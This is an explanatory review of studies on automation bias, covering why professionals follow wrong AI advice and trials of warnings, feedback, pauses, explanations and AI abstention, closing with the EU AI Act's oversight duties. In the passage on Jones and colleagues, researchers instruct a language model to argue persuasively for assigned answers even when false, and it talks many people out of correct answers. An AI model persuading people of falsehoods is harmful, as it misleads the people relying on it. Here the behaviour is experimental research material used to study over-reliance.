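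Professionals may also overstate their distrust. A doctor might feel that a careful doctor ought to be wary of AI, and answer accordingly. Gaube and colleagues thought their radiologists might have done this. If so, there is less to explain, because many of the supposed sceptics are not sceptical. Researchers could test this by letting doctors bet small sums on whether the AI is right. Doctors who say they distrust the AI but bet on it would show that they expect it to be right.

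The way distrust is measured explains why stated distrust predicts so little. It can't explain why experts accept wrong advice, so one of the other explanations is also needed.

### When following a machine is a fault

Some of these explanations describe negligence and others describe sensible behaviour. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, which they regard as negligence, someone follows a machine without consulting accessible evidence against its advice. In strong automation bias, someone considers that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They regard this as misplaced deference, which interferes with a professional's autonomy and duty to exercise judgement.

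On their account, evidence is accessible only if a person with the right training could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. A doctor who has ten minutes for 60 recommendations therefore doesn't show automation bias in the 58 cases she never checked. Any fault lies with whoever set the workload. They also exclude the Canadian judges, who deferred because of their institutions and not because they trusted the tool.

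Their main example of the strong kind is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved 29 estimates and spoiled 38 that had initially been correct. Time pressure made harmful switches more damaging but not more common. The difference between the numbers of harmful and helpful switches is small enough that it could be chance, so the experts may simply have been unable to tell when to switch.

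Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that such experts might be deferring rationally because they are unsure of themselves. They reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, whatever the user's confidence. But the user's confidence does affect whether following the system was a mistake. Suppose a pathologist is 60% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question, and an AI that is right 80% of the time, and errs independently of her, gives the other answer. The disagreement divides her odds of being right by 4 (0.8 / 0.2), from 1.5 to 0.375. She now has a 27% chance of being right, so she should switch. Had she been 90% sure, she would still have a 69% chance of being right and should keep her answer. Switching in the first case would therefore not show bias, even if the AI turned out to be wrong.

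The second reply is stronger. In its example, a loan officer knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers, but he accepts its score for a gig worker because the system has usually been right. He is at fault for ignoring a specific reason to doubt this score, even if the score is correct.

The distinction between weak and strong automation bias is also hard to apply to people who distrust AI. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute strong bias to excessive trust, citing a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024). Among players who had judged that a partner was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when an AI recommended it, whereas the same advice from an expert had no clear effect. Those players may well have thought highly of AI. But a sceptic who sees the evidence and still ends up near the AI's answer shows the behaviour of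 strong automation bias without treating the AI as an authority. She may have anchored on its answer, or she may be protecting herself.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Several of these explanations probably operate at once, so one experiment is unlikely to eliminate any of them. They do make opposite predictions about what would happen if a researcher changed one feature of the task:

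| Change | One prediction | Opposite prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts draw the suggested number at random themselves | Anchoring: it still pulls their answers | All the others: the pull disappears |
| The decisive evidence appears beside the AI's suggestion | Effort: sceptics catch many more errors | Anchoring: the suggestion pulls about as much as before |
| Experts must justify their decision, but only if they override the AI | Blame: they accept more of its errors | Effort: if a possible review makes them check more, they accept fewer |
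| The AI's developer learns what each expert decided, but no employer does | Social pressure: they follow it more | Blame: no change |
| Experts learn that an accurate AI was trained on data taken without consent | Objection on principle: they approve of it less but follow it as much | One overall attitude: they approve of it less and follow it less |

The first row would be easy to add to the Greek experiment with two more groups of teachers. One group would throw dice loaded to give a 5, then mark the exercise that deserved 8. The other would mark it without seeing any number. If the dice group ended about as far from the fair mark as the teachers who saw a colleague's 5, and the group without a number came much closer, most of the error would be due to anchoring, and a teacher's opinion of AI could have done little to prevent it.

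## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

General distrust of AI protects only weakly against over-reliance, so researchers have tried more specific measures. They have warned people about errors, told them afterwards whether the AI was right, made them wait before deciding, and changed how the AI presents its advice. Like distrust, any of these measures could reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

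### Warnings about AI errors

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with a medical setting but no doctors. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a picture of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones. For the first 60 samples, they saw each picture together with a simulated AI's label, positive or negative. The AI mislabelled ten of these samples, which all had the same fairly even mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

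The 175 university students in the first experiment read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments recruited 198 and 243 people online. Some of them read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but never got help from the AI. The table shows how often each group misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong:

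| | With the AI | Later, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First experiment: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: told nothing | 29% | 19% |
| Second experiment: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| Second experiment: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Third experiment: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third experiment: no warning | 35% | 24% |
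| Third experiment: warning but never any AI | 4% (no AI) | 6% |

In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the group told that the AI was "20% wrong" did not clearly differ from the group told that it was "80% correct". The only clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group told nothing, and only in the second half of the samples with AI labels. Telling people how often the AI errs probably helps somewhat, but the experiment doesn't establish Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stressing an AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy.

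The general warning reduced errors by about 12 percentage points in the second experiment but by only 3 in the third, where the difference could easily be due to chance. Both experiments used the same warning and task, so it makes sense to combine their results. A rough average that gives more weight to the more precise estimate is a reduction of about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 7. In the third experiment, the AI's wrong labels raised errors from 4% to 35%. A 9-point reduction would remove less than a third of that increase.

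Vicente and Matute also argue that the warning protected people after the AI was switched off. At that stage, the unwarned group made clearly more errors than the group that had never had the AI, while the warned group made about as many as that group. But the warned and unwarned groups did not clearly differ from each other, so the evidence for this protection is weak too.

The warnings did no visible harm on samples that the AI labelled correctly, where warned participants made about as many errors as unwarned ones. In the third experiment, for example, people without the AI misclassified 13% of one difficult kind of sample, while those with the AI misclassified 5% if warned and 3% if not. However, participants could check any label by looking at the colours. A doctor who can't tell from an image whether the AI is right might respond to the same warning by rejecting good advice along with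 bad.

Participants who followed the AI's mistakes often knew that it made mistakes. In the first experiment, the group told nothing about the AI's accuracy made the most errors, even though its estimate of the AI's error rate (22%) was closer to the true rate (17%) than either of the other groups' estimates. Knowing that roughly one label in five is wrong isn't enough to identify which ones are wrong. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who had used the AI said they had noticed mistakes, whether or not they had been warned. They answered at the end, so some may have noticed too late to act on it.

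Other researchers have had less success with warnings. Vicente and Matute cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which participants followed wrong advice even after learning about the AI's limitations and being told they could contradict it. They also report that encouraging negative attitudes towards AI has not consistently stopped people from accepting its errors. Trying to create distrust is a more direct test of whether it protects people than correlating their existing attitudes with their behaviour.

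### Telling people whether the AI was right

Unlike a warning about errors in general, feedback shows people when a particular system has been wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested feedback. The first three used 123, 128 and 420 psychology students at one American university. The fourth used American adults recruited online.

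All participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and gave their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model that the researchers told to argue for a particular answer even if it was false. The AI was right in all of the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

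The third experiment provides the cleanest test, because it randomly decided who would learn the correct answer after each conversation. Its fifth question was one that the participant had answered correctly and felt very sure about, with an average confidence of 95%. The AI therefore argued for the wrong answer, and this many participants adopted it:

| The AI's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
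|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an AI that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as one that had always been right. Feedback made people much less likely to follow the first AI and much more likely to follow the second. Both AIs were wrong on this question, and the two changes were about the same size, so with equal numbers of each AI, people would accept wrong answers about as often with feedback (44%) as without it (43%).

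Feedback taught participants how far to trust the adviser, but not how to recognise a wrong argument. This can still be very useful, because people learn to ignore an unreliable AI and to accept more of a reliable one's many right answers, though they also accept more of its rare mistakes. The participants who gave in to the reliable AI had some reason to, since their own certainty was a poor guide. People were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

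The AI was always wrong on the last question, so the experiment can't show how much correct advice people rejected because of feedback. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment got feedback immediately after every case and still accepted some of the AI's wrong diagnoses, so feedback does not eliminate over-reliance.

### Knowing that the AI is unreliable and still following it

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, all participants received feedback, and the last question was one they were unsure about. Participants whose AI had been wrong four times in a row later rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the AI that had always been right. Yet 61% of those with the wrong AI had adopted its answer to the last question.

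This is weaker evidence than it seems that people follow an AI they distrust. Average confidence on the last question was 21%, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of participants would have switched answers by chance. Participants also gave their ratings after the last conversation, when they had learned whether the AI was right that time too. As with the Greek teachers, these are only group averages.

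The second experiment was the same but without feedback, and the AI persuaded about 90% of participants on the last question regardless of how accurate it had been earlier. Participants did notice some of its mistakes. When the AI disagreed with them in the earlier conversations, they accepted 83% of its answers if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. At the end, they also estimated that the always-wrong AI had made false statements more often.

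Everyone in these two experiments had read that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but over-reliance persisted. There was no group without this warning, so the experiments can't show whether it helped.

### Human and AI advisers compared

The fourth experiment compared advice from GPT-5 with advice from other participants. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all five conversations, advice seekers' final answers matched the adviser's 83% of the time when the adviser was the AI and 65% when it was a human. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed, the reported rates work out to about 71% for the AI and 48% for the human.

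Nobody was told whether their adviser was a person or an AI, so the study did not test the effect of labels. Most people who talked to the AI guessed correctly. Those who talked to a person were about evenly divided, and their guess made no clear difference to whether they were persuaded. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human ones and used much more mathematics. The human advisers often had to defend an answer they had not chosen, on a subject they did not know well. The AI was therefore more persuasive than an untrained stranger, which is weak evidence of how people would treat advice from a knowledgeable colleague.

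On the last question, the AI persuaded 63% of people when it was wrong and 78% when it was right, while the human advisers persuaded 33% and 65%. People thus seem to have recognized wrong advice more often when it came from a human, though the difference between the two gaps (15 points for the AI and 32 for the human advisers) could be chance. A good record also made the AI much more persuasive than a mixed record did (90% against 55%), but it made little difference for human advisers (51% against 45%).

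### Answering first and waiting

People often recommend that experts decide for themselves before looking at an AI's output. All the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments did this, and many still gave up a correct answer they felt sure about. The same is true of Srinivasan and Thomason's doctors. Answering first is therefore not enough to prevent over-reliance, but neither study can show whether it reduces it, because neither had a group that saw the advice first.

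Having experts answer before they see an AI's advice may also increase under-reliance. The German dermatologists who rejected nearly all of an AI's useful corrections had answered before seeing its classifications. They might have rejected just as many if they had seen the classifications first, so only an experiment that randomly varies the order could show whether answering first was the cause.

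The conversations with the AI suggest that a first answer might protect people more when they are confident in it. Pooling their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI would talk 82% of people out of a correct answer if they were 50% confident in it, but 60% if they were 90% confident. Confidence mattered less for people whose first answer was wrong. The AI's correct argument would persuade 83% of them if they were 50% confident and 77% if they were 90% confident. If this holds for professionals, answering first would help most when they have good reason to be sure, and might do little for an unsure radiologist who writes down a guess.

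Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they accept the advice. Srinivasan and Thomason cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021) as showing that it can reduce over-reliance. In Srinivasan and Thomason's own test, lay people answering science questions had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer whenever their trust was above 8 out of 10. With the pause, people accepted fewer wrong answers. The sum of the rates of accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice also fell, so they had not simply stopped listening to the AI.

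Each group had about 30 people, and Srinivasan and Thomason report the pause only for this task, not for the doctors. They also tried a delay to reduce under-reliance. When trust was low, they displayed the message that the AI was thinking for ten seconds before showing its answer. This didn't help, perhaps because people had nothing to think about while they waited.

A pause gives people time to think but doesn't make them want to. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, even though they answered more questions correctly on their own.

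### Explanations and highlighted images

Explanations should help people catch an AI's mistakes if they expose bad reasoning, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Vicente and Matute describe the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding that explanations increase over-reliance. They cite a 2024 review and meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations had no clear effect on how well people performed with an AI.

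Different kinds of explanation might still have different effects. In a 2024 experiment described in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI. For some X-rays, the AI drew a box around the area it based its diagnosis on, and for others it showed similar images from earlier cases.

| | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with similar images |
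|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, warned that the boxes made physicians trust the AI more quickly whether it was right or wrong. But the boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by only 2.5 points when it was wrong, and the smaller difference may be due to chance. On these figures, physicians would be more accurate with boxes than with similar images as long as the AI was right more than a quarter of the time. If the AI was right in 90% of cases, their accuracy would average about 86% with boxes and 79% with similar images.

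When the advice was wrong, physicians were wrong about three-quarters of the time with either kind of explanation, so neither kind protected them much. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

The third experiment by Jones and colleagues did compare an AI that argued its case with one that gave only its answer. On the final question, where the AI was always wrong, 42% of participants adopted its answer after a conversation and 17% after the bare answer. Bare answers therefore look safer, but the earlier questions show their cost. These are the acceptance rates among participants who received no feedback, for questions on which the AI disagreed with them:

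| | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| Bare answer | 25% | 32% |

When the AI gave no arguments, participants accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers and far fewer right ones, and they could no longer tell the two apart. Conversation with the AI had helped them judge its answers, but this benefit seems to depend on already knowing something about the question. In the first two experiments, when people were unsure of their own answer to the last question, the AI persuaded them of false answers about as easily as true ones.

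### Reasons why the AI might be wrong

Srinivasan and Thomason had more success with explanations of why the AI's answer might be wrong. When a participant's trust was above 8, the AI gave one or two reasons to doubt its recommendation, such as another diagnosis that would fit the symptoms. They tested this with the doctors and with lay people.

Across the doctors and two groups of lay people, these counter-explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23% when trust was high. The sum of the two error rates fell by 19% to 36%, so participants were not just rejecting all advice. In one lay group, people whose trust was high were less accurate when they always saw counter-explanations than when they never saw them. Perhaps people stop reading counter-explanations that appear with every answer.

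One weakness of the comparison is that a counter-explanation can change how much someone later trusts the AI, so the high-trust decisions in the two groups may differ in other ways. Counting every decision on which the person and the AI disagreed avoids this problem, but the benefit was then smaller. Each group also had only 20 doctors.

When trust was low, Srinivasan and Thomason used the opposite remedy and gave reasons in favour of the AI's answer. People then rejected less of its correct advice. But when the doctors saw these reasons all the time, their decisions became less accurate. A hospital would find it hard to apply either remedy only when needed, because the software would need a measure of the doctor's trust. The researchers could not reliably infer trust from behaviour, and few doctors would want to rate their trust after every patient.

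An AI can also display its confidence. Srinivasan and Thomason's simulated AI always did so, and for the doctors the displayed confidence matched its actual accuracy. But the experiment had no group without confidence figures, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

An AI that can tell when it is likely to be wrong could decline to give advice in those cases. People would then have no wrong advice to accept, but they might treat the remaining advice differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) with 455 people recruited online, who made eight decisions about personal finance. For some participants, the AI declined to advise on two of the earlier decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions,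 where it always gave one.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of the AI declining to advise clearly differed between the two groups, although the small drop in the second row could be chance. The people in the first row were the 30% or so with the highest opinion of their own skills, not finance professionals. When the AI always gave advice, they became less willing to accept it as the experiment went on. Wolczynski and colleagues think that repeatedly weighing advice against their own judgement tired them, and that an AI that sometimes stayed silent reduced the effort. Those given that AI did report less mental effort, but only at the end, so the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

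All the advice in the experiment was sound, so the increase in acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3% is a reduction in under-reliance. It does not directly measure over-reliance, which the same effect could even make worse. Participants had read that this AI would advise when its input was judged to be beneficial, which gave them a reason to take the advice it did give more seriously. If their acceptance of wrong advice rose in the same proportion, the AI would have to withhold more than 28% of its wrong advice to keep the number of accepted errors from rising (1 − 38.2/53.3). An AI could easily do this if it were good at recognising its own mistakes, but it might not if it were confident in its wrong answers.

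The experiment didn't test how well an AI can choose when to stay silent, because the researchers chose the silent cases at random. Where one group's AI stayed silent, the group whose AI always advised received two recommendations to pick a particular option that was sound but sometimes no better than the person's own choice. Some of the difference between the groups might therefore come from irritation at unhelpful advice. Wolczynski and colleagues checked whether people who faced more disagreement accepted less advice afterwards and found no sign of it.

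### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

European law relies heavily on people to catch errors of this kind. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI that evaluates students' learning. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency known as automation bias.

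These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The trials give little support to the idea that awareness alone prevents over-reliance. Vicente and Matute used a general warning, which is about the simplest way to make an overseer aware of AI errors. In their third experiment, participants with the AI read this warning but still made eight times as many errors on the critical samples as participants without the AI. The warning was about the AI's mistakes, while Article 14 mentions people's tendency to go along with them. A warning about that tendency might work better, but none of these experiments tested one.

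Article 14 requires more than awareness, and the power to override a system matters because an overseer who notices an error can't act on it without that power. But Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to tell overseers afterwards whether the AI was right. A screening clinic could do this by showing radiologists later biopsy results beside the AI's original suggestions. If the students' results carry over to radiologists, this would help most when the AI is inaccurate. A clinic with an accurate AI would still need another way to catch its occasional mistakes.
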